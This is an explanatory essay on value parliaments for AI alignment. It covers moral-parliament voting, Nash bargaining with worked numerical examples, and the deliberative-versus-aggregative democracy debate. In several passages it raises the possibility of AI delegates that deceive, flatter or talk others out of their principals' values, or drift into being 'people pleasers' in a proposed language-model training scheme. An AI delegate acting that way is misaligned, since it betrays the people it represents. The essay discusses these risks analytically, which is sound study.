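# Deliberation and bargaining among delegates for conflicting human values

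## A parliament of values and how its delegates can decide

A value parliament is a real or imagined assembly in which delegates for different human values decide what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should do. Each value has seats in proportion to its support. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people would want, and it addresses the problem that people want different things. Some of their disputes would end if everyone had the same information, but others are about what is good or right. A developer who wants to build an AI system that serves "human values" therefore has to decide whose values to include and what happens when they conflict.

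Giving every value some seats addresses the question of whose values are represented, but leaves open how the delegates reach a decision. They might vote, or trade favours until they have a deal. They might also argue, in which case some of them may change what they want. The philosophers who devised the model had voting and trading in mind, and intended it for a different problem.

### The moral parliament

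That problem was how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised it in the blog post *Moral uncertainty* (2009), while working on it with his colleague Toby Ord. Newberry and Ord gave a fuller account in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

In the original form of the moral parliament, a person gives each of several rival moral theories a credence, which is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. With one delegate per percentage point, the parliament has a hundred members. Here and later, a delegate is whoever or whatever speaks and votes in the parliament for someone or something else. The delegates negotiate before they vote. They may trade votes on different motions, propose a new option, or agree to back a compromise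 that both sides can accept. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion, and the person does what the parliament decides.

Under an ordinary majority vote, a theory with 51 of 100 seats could ignore the other 49, and negotiation would be pointless. So the delegates believe that each motion is settled by a lottery in which an option that receives *v* of the *N* votes has a *v*/*N* chance of winning. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. In a parliament of 100, switching one vote from option X to option Y moves one percentage point of probability from X to Y. If a delegation values the two options at *u*(X) and *u*(Y), that switch changes its expected value by (*u*(Y) − *u*(X))/100, however everyone else votes. Because every vote changes the odds, a large delegation has a reason to negotiate for a small one's votes, and the small one can trade them.

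The delegates negotiate and vote as if the lottery were real, but the parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes. A real lottery would occasionally choose an option that nearly everyone rejects. Pretending to hold one avoids this while keeping the incentive to compromise.

Bostrom illustrated the result with a person who gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise the total happiness in the world) and 90% to moral egoism (the view that one should look after oneself). The egoist delegates get their way on most matters, and the utilitarian delegates give up their influence on those in exchange for getting their way on one they consider enormously important. The person therefore donates part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise lives selfishly. Delegates can choose where to use their influence, but they cannot gain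 more overall by declaring every issue to be of the highest importance, because a theory's number of seats depends only on how probable the person thinks it is.

Bostrom presented all this as a kind of metaphor, which he thought was roughly right but somewhat underdetermined. In a later comment, reproduced in the LessWrong forum thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he added that the delegates should not use blackmail, though he had not fully specified what that ruled out. He also said he had not defined who sets the agenda.

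### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would benefit her most, and the curry least. She divides her credence between four moral views, which are represented by a hundred delegates in her parliament.

| View | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40 | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
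| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count too, clams hardly at all | 30 | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Animal Welfare: all animals count, clams included | 10 | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20 | impermissible | permissible | permissible |

(Curry is "impermissible" on the first two views only because those views demand the option with the most welfare, and another dish gives Kira more.)

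Older methods handle the case without any negotiation, and they give different results. One is to follow the single theory in which Kira has most confidence, which yields the pork pie. Another is to pick the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. A third is to take how much better or worse each dish is under each theory, multiply by Kira's credence in that theory, and add up the results. Here the curry probably wins, since much more is at stake for the pig and the clams than for Kira's palate. Newberry and Ord point out that each of these methods can be redescribed as a parliament with deal-making forbidden. In the first, the largest party rules. The second is approval voting, in which delegates may approve as many options as they like, and the third is range voting, in which delegates score the options and the highest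 total wins.

Sixty of the hundred delegates are firmly against the pork pie, and ten are as firmly against the linguine. Few rank the curry first, but nobody strongly objects to it. If the delegates can negotiate, those for Animal Welfare have a clear motive to draw votes away from the linguine, and everyone outside Human Welfare has a motive to draw votes away from the pie. Newberry and Ord conclude that the parliament would most plausibly recommend the curry, though they grant that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

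The caution is justified because curry is the Human Welfare delegates' last choice. They would prefer any lottery that gives the other dishes some chance. If dinner is the only motion, nobody can offer them enough to make them join a unanimous vote for curry. Curry could still win if the other 60 delegates outvoted these 40, but the Vertebrate Welfare delegates slightly prefer linguine and would also want something in return. The compromise becomes easy once there are other motions on the agenda, because a delegation can then give way on dinner in exchange for something it cares about more.

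The scope of the agenda therefore matters. A parliament could meet to decide one meal, dinners in general, or, in a single meeting, every choice of Kira's life. A wide agenda leaves more room for trades but is much harder to work out, while a narrow one can lead to a cycle in which every option loses to another. Newberry and Ord describe three equally probable theories that rank the options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

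A commenter in the LessWrong thread gave a starker case, with a single decision between two options, A and B. The first theory holds that A is vastly worse than B. The second, which the person finds very slightly more probable, holds that A is a tiny bit better. With no other motion to trade on and no third option, the first theory's delegate has nothing to offer, and A wins. That delegate might still have had a reason to give for B, if the other delegate could consider it.

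### From theories to people

Writers on AI took up the parliament as a way to handle many people's values as well as one person's doubts. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) combines the two uses. It describes an AI system that simulates a parliament of "stakeholders representing different values", but its worked example allocates delegates by the probability that each theory is true: 40% for utilitarianism and 30% each for Kantianism and virtue ethics. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) bases representation on people's values instead. He proposes aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) to a process that responds to every person's entire set of values. Everyone's moral theories would then get "a seat at the table in a real life moral parliament". John favors this partly because, if one theory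 determined the future and turned out to be wrong, everything of value might be lost.

Seats are counted the same way in a value parliament, but they represent how many people hold a view rather than how confident one person is in it. Forty seats for Human Welfare, which earlier meant that Kira was 40% confident in it, now mean that 40 people in every hundred hold it, and all of them may be certain of it.

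Some features of the original proposal do not work with real delegates. The pretend lottery works because the delegates are imaginary, so whoever imagines them can stipulate what they believe. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the deception would be obvious to delegates in a real parliament, at least over time. A parliament of real representatives, or of AI systems that remember previous sessions, must therefore either hold a real lottery, which a view with 2% support will sometimes win, or count votes openly, which removes much of the majority's motive to seek minority support. Bostrom could also rule out blackmail by stipulation, but an assembly of people needs a rule against it and someone to enforce that rule.

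The larger change is in the principal, the person or group for whom a delegate speaks. A human principal can read, listen, find out that it was wrong about the facts, and sometimes come to care about something new. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website built around such principals. An AI agent interviews a user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and submits opinions to debates that the user need not attend or even know about. The agents also draft statements that the whole group might adopt. They rank one another's drafts, and the site computes a winner from the rankings. According to Low and colleagues, the agents "do not hold perspectives of their own". Users who change their minds, or find that the agent got their views wrong, can rewrite or withdraw what it submitted, and the site recomputes the winner after every such edit.

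### The missing rule for a delegate who is convinced

In the negotiation period Newberry and Ord describe, delegates trade votes, propose options and form pacts. Although they write of "intertheoretic dialogue" and genuine compromise, they give no rule for what happens when a utilitarian delegate finds a Kantian delegate's argument sound.

The gap is natural for theories, because a theory is a fixed set of claims. If a utilitarian delegate came to accept Kant's view, the seats would no longer match the credences they are meant to reflect. A good argument for Kantianism needs to reach the person whose parliament it is, who can then raise her credence in Kantianism and give it more seats in the next parliament. Newberry and Ord's method, like its rivals, takes the credences as given, so all the persuading happens before the parliament meets.

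Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, simplify the parliament further. The players in their model are moral theories "rather than people", and the paper describes talk of theories bargaining as "only metaphorical". A formula, the Nash bargaining solution, replaces the debate, so a player's views cannot change partway through. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains, each raised to the power of that player's weight.

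Contributors to the LessWrong thread did notice the assumption. One remarked that everybody had been imagining delegates with "fixed personalities", and suggested letting two delegates adjust each other's preferences for the length of a session, as "a kind of 'persuasion'". This would still be an exchange, in which each side changes a little because the other does. Another contributor objected that delegates who can persuade can also plead, flatter, frame issues to their advantage and deceive, and that none of this belongs in a theory of how to act on one's moral credences.

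*Automated Parliaments* builds the same preference for compromise over conversion into a proposed training scheme for language models that act as the delegates. Each delegate represents one theory, such as deontology (the ethics of duties and prohibitions), utilitarianism or virtue ethics. It writes an answer to a moral question, which every other delegate then edits in turn. A scoring model for each theory rates the results between 0 and 1, and the answer with the highest total, weighted by credence, wins. A delegate earns a bonus when its edit produces the leading answer, but only if its own theory's scoring model rates that edit above a set threshold. Without the threshold, a delegate could do well by forgetting its theory and becoming, in the proposal's words, a "people pleaser". The project tested only the scoring step, so how such delegates would behave is unknown. On 20 test questions,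 models that had seen human-scored examples had 57.3% less error than those given a simpler prompt.

The excuse for the gap no longer holds when the delegates represent people. Kira's credences and her parliament are in the same head, so a change in one passes to the other. But a farmer's delegate may hear an argument in the chamber that the farmer has never heard and would accept immediately. The seats do not shift automatically when that happens, so someone has to decide whether the delegate may change its vote. An earlier design from outside the parliamentary tradition did give reasons a role. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2018) proposes a moral council that advises an autonomous system, as the cricket advises Pinocchio. Its members are software "avatars" of the system's stakeholders. Each avatar says whether an action is moral and gives reasons, and a formal method for weighing arguments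 against one another works out what the avatars agree on.

### One question, settled three ways

Voting, trading and arguing are easiest to compare when the same two delegates try each in turn. In this example, an AI system operates a dam on instructions from a value parliament. One delegate has 60 votes and represents people who put farm livelihoods first. The other has 40 and represents people who value the river's wildlife for its own sake. They must decide whether to keep the gates shut all spring and summer to save water for irrigation, or open them for a while so that fish can spawn.

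Aggregation combines the delegates' existing preferences into one decision. The farm delegate votes to keep the gates shut, the river delegate votes to open them, and the gates stay shut by 60 to 40. A different rule might give a different result. A lottery would give the gates a 40% chance of opening, and a scoring system would take into account how strongly each delegate feels. Whatever the rule, the delegates don't need to talk to each other, and neither changes their view.

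Bargaining means reaching agreement through offers, concessions, promises and threats while each side's aims stay fixed. The river delegate offers to support a new irrigation canal if the gates open for two weeks in May. The farm delegate asks for a storage pond as well, the river delegate hints that it could oppose the canal, and they settle on the canal and the two weeks. Each delegate compares the offers with its disagreement point, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. Here the disagreement point is a straight vote, which the farm delegate would win, so the river delegate has to offer something in return for opening the gates.

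Deliberation is the exchange of reasons meant to change what the participants believe or want. This time the river delegate brings records showing that the fish spawn within two weeks in May, before the crops need water. The farm delegate had assumed that opening the gates would reduce the harvest, so it drops its objection. This is a factual update, because the delegate has changed a belief about the world but still wants what it wanted before. Suppose the river delegate then argues that a living river is worth some lost harvest even if no human ever benefits, and the farm delegate thinks it over and agrees. This is a value update, a change in what a delegate treats as worth pursuing for its own sake.

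The bargain and the factual argument both open the gates for the same two weeks, but the two results rest on different things. If the canal project collapses, the farm delegate has no further reason to honour the bargain, whereas the spawning records are as good a reason as they ever were. The argument also cost the river side nothing. On the other hand, the records might be false. And after the value update, 60 votes that belong to farmers are in the hands of somebody who no longer shares the farmers' priorities, and the farmers were not in the room. (Actual negotiations mix the modes, of course. An offer tells the other side something about what one wants, and plenty of arguments have a threat inside them.)

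Should arguments be able to change delegates' positions? In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems entrusted with high-stakes decisions should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response, and that this would be much better than locking in the values people hold today. The matter is more delicate for a delegate than for an AI system that decides on its own account, because the delegate would be changing someone else's priorities. If some changes are legitimate, the parliament must settle whether delegates may only correct factual errors or may also change values, and whether either kind of change needs the principal's approval. Once arguments can move votes, every delegate also has a motive to make persuasive arguments, whether or not they are sound. It is unclear what would stop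 a clever or dishonest delegate from talking the others out of the values their principals sent them to defend.

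## What bargaining between fixed positions yields

Delegates with fixed positions can still make deals, and clever talkers can't sway them. Economists have a theory of which deal they should reach, and it is precise enough to apply to numerical examples.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The core of the theory comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) what agreement two rational people should expect when they could cooperate in several ways, some better for one and some for the other. In his example, Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each object has a utility for each man, a number for how much he wants it. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box, and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat. Bill gives up objects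 worth 8 to him for objects worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up objects worth 4 to him for objects worth 9, a gain of 5. The product of the two gains is 60, the highest of any possible swap.

Adding the gains would be simpler, but Bill's and Jack's gains have no common unit. Doubling every number in Jack's column changes nothing about Jack, yet a sum would then count his gains twice, which could change which swap ranks best. The product doubles for every possible swap, so the same swap still has the largest product.

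Nash did not just assume the product. He set down conditions that an agreement between rational people ought to meet, and proved that only the option with the highest product meets them all. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state the conditions as four axioms:

- Scale invariance: changing the units of one side's utility makes no difference to the agreement.
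- Pareto optimality: no other option is at least as good for every side and better for some side.
- Symmetry: if the sides have the same utilities and the same fallback, they do equally well.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the sides would not have chosen anyway leaves the agreement as it was.

The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the option with the highest product gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No available option can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that option and the first one would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the options therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the two sides and has one edge along the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the option that gives each side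 1. By the last axiom, removing the extra options doesn't change this choice.

Nash's bargainers were equally skilled, which is what symmetry expresses. A parliament with unequal delegations needs weights, and so did Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, since a person may be far more confident in one moral theory than in another. The version they use drops symmetry and picks the option *a* with the highest value of

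(u₁(a) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^w₂

with a further factor for each further side. Here u is what the option is worth to a side, d is what that side gets at the disagreement point, and w is its share of the seats or of the credence. Options that leave any side below its disagreement point are out of the running.

The exponents result from treating every delegate as a separate, equal bargainer and multiplying all their gains together, as a contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* observed. Sixty delegates with the same view contribute the same factor sixty times, so that factor is raised to the sixtieth power. For the same reason, a party cannot gain by splitting into two parties that want the same thing.

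### Dividing a reserve

To illustrate the formula, suppose an AI system manages a nature reserve on instructions from a value parliament, and the delegates must decide what share *x* of the land to farm. The farming delegates have 60 seats and value the outcome at *x*, while the conservation delegates have 40 and value it at 1 − *x*. If they fail to agree, the land goes to a quarry company and both sides get 0.

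The solution is the *x* that maximizes x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4. At the peak, farming a little more land must raise the first factor by the same proportion as it lowers the second, so 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6. A majority vote would have given the farmers the whole reserve.

Suppose the quarry company has promised the farmers land elsewhere, worth 0.3 to them, if its purchase goes through. Only what they get above 0.3 counts as a gain, so the quantity to maximise is (x − 0.3)^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, and the answer rises to x = 0.72. The farmers first collect their 0.3, and the two sides then split the remaining 0.7 in the ratio 60 to 40. The seats and everyone's opinion of the reserve haven't changed, so the conservation side loses another 12% of the land only because the farmers have less to fear from a breakdown.

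A side can also improve its position by making a breakdown worse for the other. If the farmers could arrange that failed talks would make the conservation side lose a neighbouring marsh as well, worth 0.2, the farmed share would again be 0.72. The larger party gains more by lowering its opponent's fallback than by raising its own by the same amount. Each unit taken off the conservation side's fallback adds 0.6 to *x*, while each unit added to the farmers' own fallback adds only 0.4. The threat doesn't have to be carried out, provided that it is believable.

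Nash kept threats out of his 1950 paper by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without consent. Real delegates would need a disagreement point (the outcome if they fail to agree) that they cannot manipulate.

### Where the disagreement point comes from

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is a strike or a lockout, and both sides can estimate their losses. Nothing comparable happens when two moral theories in one person's head fail to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, as something to choose, and judge the candidates by the results they produce. It could be each theory's worst available outcome, a fixed default such as doing nothing, or a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to the person's credence in it. The choice is less open for a value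 parliament, since something will happen to the reserve if the delegates fail to agree, but the parliament's designer can still decide what happens.

Using the worst available outcome as the baseline for bargaining gives a great deal of power to whoever can add options, even though it sounds neutral. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker named Abdullah has four applications and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

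| Application | Value if all sentient creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, but proposing them changes the result just as a threat would. Without them, and with equal credence in the two views, the worst outcome is 10 for the first view and 0 for the second, and the formula favours eradicating the disease (5 × 9 = 45, against 0 for the cash). With them, the first view's worst outcome drops to −50. The products become 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease and 60 × 10 = 600 for the cash, so the formula now favours the cash, which is the humans-only view's first choice.

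Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is worse for everyone than another option on the list, which excludes the one with the rats. Their rule would not exclude a proposal that is slightly better for its sponsors than any other option but terrible for the other side.

Kaczmarek and colleagues base their disagreement point on the marketplace. Each theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and the disagreement point is the outcome if each share is spent as its theory recommends, without trades. The shares already reflect the weights, so the exponents can be equal. In the reserve example, the farmers start with 60% of the land, and since no trade would improve on that for both sides, *x* is again 0.6.

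In their case of Jane, a trade is available. She wants to give away her savings and is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment so that more happy people exist, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them and favours contraception. If half the money goes to each cause, the effects cancel out and the result scores 0 on both views. Malaria nets do some good on both views, scoring 3 on a scale where each view's favourite cause scores 10. The Nash solution puts all the money into nets, though the two views still disagree about whether it is good to create people.

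With credences of 80% and 20%, the utilitarians would no longer agree to that deal, because they score 6 without it. A smaller deal would still help both sides. If the anti-natalists give up their 20% of the money, the utilitarians match it, and the combined 40% goes to nets, the utilitarians' score rises from 6 to 7.2 and the anti-natalists' from −6 to −4.8. Fair shares do not end threats, though, because a delegation may be able to threaten to use its share to spoil things for another.

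### Compromises, lotteries and the size of the agenda

The reserve can be farmed in any proportion, but many decisions are either-or. In the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. If the disagreement point is a credence-weighted lottery, no other option is better on both views, so the bargaining solution is to eat meat with 90% probability. The seriousness of the wrong makes no difference, because the formula has no common unit for comparing a slight preference on one view with a grave wrong on another.

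It also makes no distinction between dividing the reserve and holding a lottery for it. Farming 60% of the reserve gives the farmers 0.6 and the conservationists 0.4. A lottery that gives the farmers a 60% chance of the whole reserve and the conservationists a 40% chance has the same average result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the approach, because they doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it. One possible answer is that the first part of the budget matters more to such people than the last. On this view, 1 − *x* is also a poor description of what conservation delegates want if they would hate to gamble the whole reserve.

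Bargaining yields better results when both sides like a third option nearly as much as their favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a case in which each of two theories rates its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. The compromise wins at any credence in either theory from 30% to 70%.

Deciding several questions together can create such a compromise. In another of their cases, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory that gives most weight to the money and a common-sense theory that gives most weight to the killing. If she takes the questions one at a time, she tosses a coin for each under the formula, and the result averages 0 on both theories, given the example's values. If she takes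 them together, she can follow each theory on the question it weights more heavily. She lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories.

So the verdict depends on how the choices are bundled. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious defect, because any bundle smaller than a plan for one's entire life looks arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that bundles have a natural limit, because the options are the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide among four combinations, but nobody can decide on a plan for every contingency until death. This rule is reasonable for one person, but in a parliament somebody has to decide which choices go into the same session, and that person can determine whether the result is a trade or a coin toss.

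Greaves's slides include the case of a theory that is indifferent between all the options. Its gain is always 0, so the product of the gains is 0 for every option and the formula favors none of them. A large parliament would run into this constantly, because most delegations will have no view on most questions. The obvious fix is to leave those delegations out of the calculation, or to widen the agenda until they have something to gain.

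Even the 0.6 depends on accepting Nash's axioms, and rival solutions often replace the last one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of its best possible result. Suppose the farmers and conservationists had equal seats and the law forbade farming more than half the reserve. Nash's solution is to farm half, just as it would be without the law. The farmers then get everything the law allows them, and the conservationists get half of what they could have had. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is to farm one third, which gives each side two thirds of its best possible result, and neither split is clearly wrong.

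In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than the older method of adding up credence-weighted scores, at least when that method first puts the theories on a common scale. In the journal version (2024), they called it an open question which method was better.

### A mistake about the facts

In a variation on the original reserve example, both sides still get 0 without agreement, but somebody has invented a way to farm the reserve that leaves most of the wildlife in place. The method is worth 0.8 to each side. But the conservation delegates have misread the evidence and think it would drive out most of the animals, so they value it at 0.2.

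On those beliefs, the weighted product for the new method is 0.8^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or about 0.46, compared with about 0.51 for the plain division at x = 0.6. The delegates therefore reject the method, which the conservation side believes is no better than ordinary farming on 80% of the land. Correcting that one belief raises the product for the new method to 0.8. Both sides then accept it, and the farmers gain 0.2 and the conservationists gain 0.4.

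The bargaining worked correctly both times, but one of the numbers that went into it was wrong the first time. A side's utility for an option combines what the side wants with what it expects the option to do, and the formula can't separate the two. Bargaining therefore carries a factual error into the result, even when the error hurts everyone.

A defender of bargaining can answer that the farmers will fetch the wildlife records because they stand to gain 0.2 by doing so. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, credits Kaczmarek with a similar suggestion, that bargainers have a motive to look for non-moral information that would persuade others to accept what the bargainers already want. This works when the truth helps whoever has it. But if the mistake ran the other way, and the conservation side believed the method was worth 0.8 to them when it was really worth 0.2, they would accept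 it and end up with half of what the plain division would have given them. The farmers would be 0.2 better off and have no reason to correct the mistake. An independent briefing before the offers begin might catch both errors, but then the delegates would be doing something besides bargaining.

### The case for fixed positions

Against all this, bargaining can settle a question on which nobody is ever going to convert. Plant describes two friends who want to have dinner together. One will eat only at vegan restaurants, and the other would rather have meat but isn't that fussed. They go to vegan restaurants, and the second friend gets to choose the bar next time they go for drinks. If dinner had to wait until one of them won the argument about meat, they might never eat. The weakness of such deals is that they follow the balance of power. Should the farmers come back after the next count with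 70 seats, the same formula gives them 70% of the reserve, and the conservationists have no argument on record that anyone accepted. (Whether people owe a deal of this kind any respect is something democratic theorists dispute.)

The formula protects minorities, at least in theory. If any side gains nothing, the product is 0, so that outcome can never win while another option gives every side something. Even a delegation with one seat in a hundred would keep 1% of the reserve. But this protection depends on the disagreement point. If a breakdown in talks leads to a simple majority vote on the reserve alone, the farmers get everything without a deal, and the other side has nothing to offer them.

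Plant calls it overpowering when a majority overrides a minority, and expects this to be rare because the majority may want the minority's cooperation later. That seems right for friends choosing restaurants, but it is less reassuring when the majority expects to stay a majority or the decision cannot be undone.

A tiny delegation can also have too much power. If a breakdown in bargaining would be catastrophic for a group with 99% of the seats but would barely hurt a group with 1%, the Nash solution can give the 1% exactly what it wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt calculate that this happens roughly when the majority cares less than a hundredth as much about which option wins as about avoiding the breakdown.

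The third attraction of fixed delegates is that they are harder to manipulate. Flattery and emotional framing cannot change their values. Exaggeration doesn't work either, at least in its crudest form. Kaczmarek and colleagues show that multiplying all of one side's utilities by ten does not change the solution.

A delegation can still lie about other things. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, but real delegates have to rely heavily on what they tell one another. If the conservationists falsely convinced the farmers that a wealthy charity would give the conservationists land worth 0.3 if talks broke down, the farmed share would fall from 0.6 to 0.42. So bargaining protects a delegate's values from a persuasive opponent, but the opponent can still mislead it about fallbacks and consequences.

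### What the formula takes as given

Suppose the farmers' fallback, the 0.3, is land their grandparents took by force from the conservationists' grandparents. The solution is still 0.72. Bargaining improves on what each side already has, so an injustice in the starting positions carries over into the agreement, just as the factual error did.

The natural reply is to fix the starting positions by rule, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do with their proportional shares. This is fairly uncontroversial for one person's moral theories, because credence is the only basis for setting the shares. But different people disagree about what the starting positions should be. Farmers may think that those who work the land deserve more of it than their numbers alone would give them, and conservationists may think nobody is entitled to destroy a habitat at all. The delegates cannot settle on a fair starting point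 by bargaining, because they would already need a starting point to bargain from.

The result also doesn't depend on why the delegates want the land. If the conservationists were replaced by 40 delegates who wanted it kept as a place to torment animals for fun, and who also valued the outcome at 1 − *x*, they would still get 40% of the reserve. A person using the formula to handle her own moral doubts is mostly safe from this, because she gives hardly any credence to views she finds monstrous. A value parliament has no such filter because it allocates seats by popularity.

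Its defenders can reply that the designers could take some options off the agenda, as a bill of rights does. Going further would require someone to judge whose values are bad, which would be a frightening power to give anyone. They can also argue that moral criticism belongs outside the chamber. If cruelty is wrong, people can try to persuade its supporters, and it will lose seats as it loses support.

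The second reply assumes that delegates inside the chamber would not interfere with such persuasion. Plant raises a difficulty with this assumption in the case of a single person's delegates. Suppose a person is 60% confident that fighting poverty is the priority and 40% confident that AI safety is, and she expects that studying more moral philosophy would leave her evenly split. Delegates who are certain of their own theory will judge the proposal to study by how it would change their share of her resources. The delegates who favor fighting poverty would lose a sixth of their share, so they would oppose the study whatever she might learn from it. Plant tentatively suggests adding some delegates who have not made up their minds.

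## The dispute between deliberative and aggregative democrats

The bargaining formula takes each side's preferences as given, including cruel ones. Democratic theorists have long disagreed about whether a fair procedure should treat citizens' preferences that way. They are trying to explain legitimacy, or what makes a collective decision binding on the people who voted against it. Aggregative democrats hold that a decision is legitimate if it counted everyone's preferences equally under a fair rule. Deliberative democrats add that people who impose a decision owe those who disagree reasons they could accept, so a procedure should test preferences in open discussion before counting them.

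### The case for simply counting

In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, the philosopher Christian List (2017) reviews three arguments for majority rule in choices between two options. The arguments come from social choice theory, the study of rules that turn individual votes or preferences into a collective decision.

One argument for majority rule is about fairness. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when somebody changes their vote. Another argument is about accuracy, and applies when one option is correct. If three voters each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, and this probability approaches 100% as more such voters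 join. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this in the eighteenth century. The last argument is that the majority's choice satisfies more people than the alternative would. That also makes it the better choice for total welfare, provided everyone has the same amount at stake.

Much of the appeal of aggregation is that voters don't have to explain their votes. Nobody judges their motives, and a shy or busy person counts for as much as an eloquent one.

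### How politics shapes preferences

Social choice theorists usually take voters' preferences as given, but deliberative democrats reply that politics helped to form them. According to Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), a founding text of the deliberative school, democratic politics "shapes the identity and interests of citizens". If so, a vote partly measures the effects of earlier politics.

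Jon Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, illustrates the problem with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Under a rule that goes by the fox's preferences, he counts as losing nothing when somebody else gets the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he will never have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. He lists other causes that he thinks should not shape what people want, including conformity, a craving for novelty and habit, though he admits that he can't say what a properly formed preference would be.

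The economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted that politics shapes preferences but drew the opposite conclusion. He called the people's will "the product and not the motive power of the political process". He thought that if politicians manufacture what voters want, democracy can hardly mean carrying out the voters' will. He treated it as a method for choosing leaders, who compete for votes much as firms compete for customers. On this view, more political discussion mostly gives politicians more opportunities to shape what voters want.

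Adam Przeworski, a political scientist, made a related objection in 1998, which he called ideological domination. He held that political arguments are mostly about what policies will cause and only rarely about ultimate aims, and that ordinary people have few ways of checking the causal claims. This benefits whoever can afford to repeat such a claim. Suppose company owners convince their workers that a tax on profits would cost jobs. The workers then oppose the tax to protect their jobs. Their values haven't changed and their reasoning is sound, but if the claim is false, discussion has turned them against their own interests. Elster saw the same danger even without dishonesty, because a group that would profit from a particular arrangement tends to believe whichever economic theory makes that arrangement the only route to the common good.

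Deliberative democrats reply that advertising, party loyalty and resignation shape preferences even without deliberation, and that in a discussion opponents can at least answer back. This seems right but incomplete, because opponents also need the means to answer. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two leading defenders of deliberation, acknowledge this in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*. They expect deliberation to go better when the participants are well informed, have roughly equal resources and take their opponents' views seriously, all of which are advantages that Przeworski's workers lack.

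### Preferences that affect other people

A preference can be unjust as well as misinformed. Elster thinks aggregative theories confuse the market with the forum, the public space where citizens make decisions together. A shopper's choice mainly affects the shopper, so nobody else has much standing to criticise it, but a citizen's vote affects other people, who may reasonably object if it rests on spite or sadism. Another of Elster's examples is the desire for an income twice the average, which can leave everybody worse off if everybody pursues it. Aggregation also covers only those who vote. Elster says a voting rule might stop living people from dumping garbage in one another's backyards but won't stop them from dumping it on later generations.

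An aggregative democrat can accept all of this and still object that anyone with the power to strike out other people's votes will be tempted to use it for private ends. Removing bad preferences could therefore easily do more harm than counting them. Elster answers that public discussion may change people's preferences, so censorship isn't the only alternative to counting them as they stand. He takes this idea, in an admittedly stylised form, from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and finds two steps in it.

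The first step is that people in a public debate can't argue for an option just because it is good for them. The delegates who want to torment animals would have to offer a reason others might share, and it is hard to think of one. The second is that people who keep speaking for the common good eventually come to care about it. Elster compares this to Pascal's advice that those who act as if they believe in God will end up believing. But he warns that if people change only because it is uncomfortable to say one thing and mean another, discussion is just one more irrelevant cause of their preferences. The defender needs the reasons themselves to move people.

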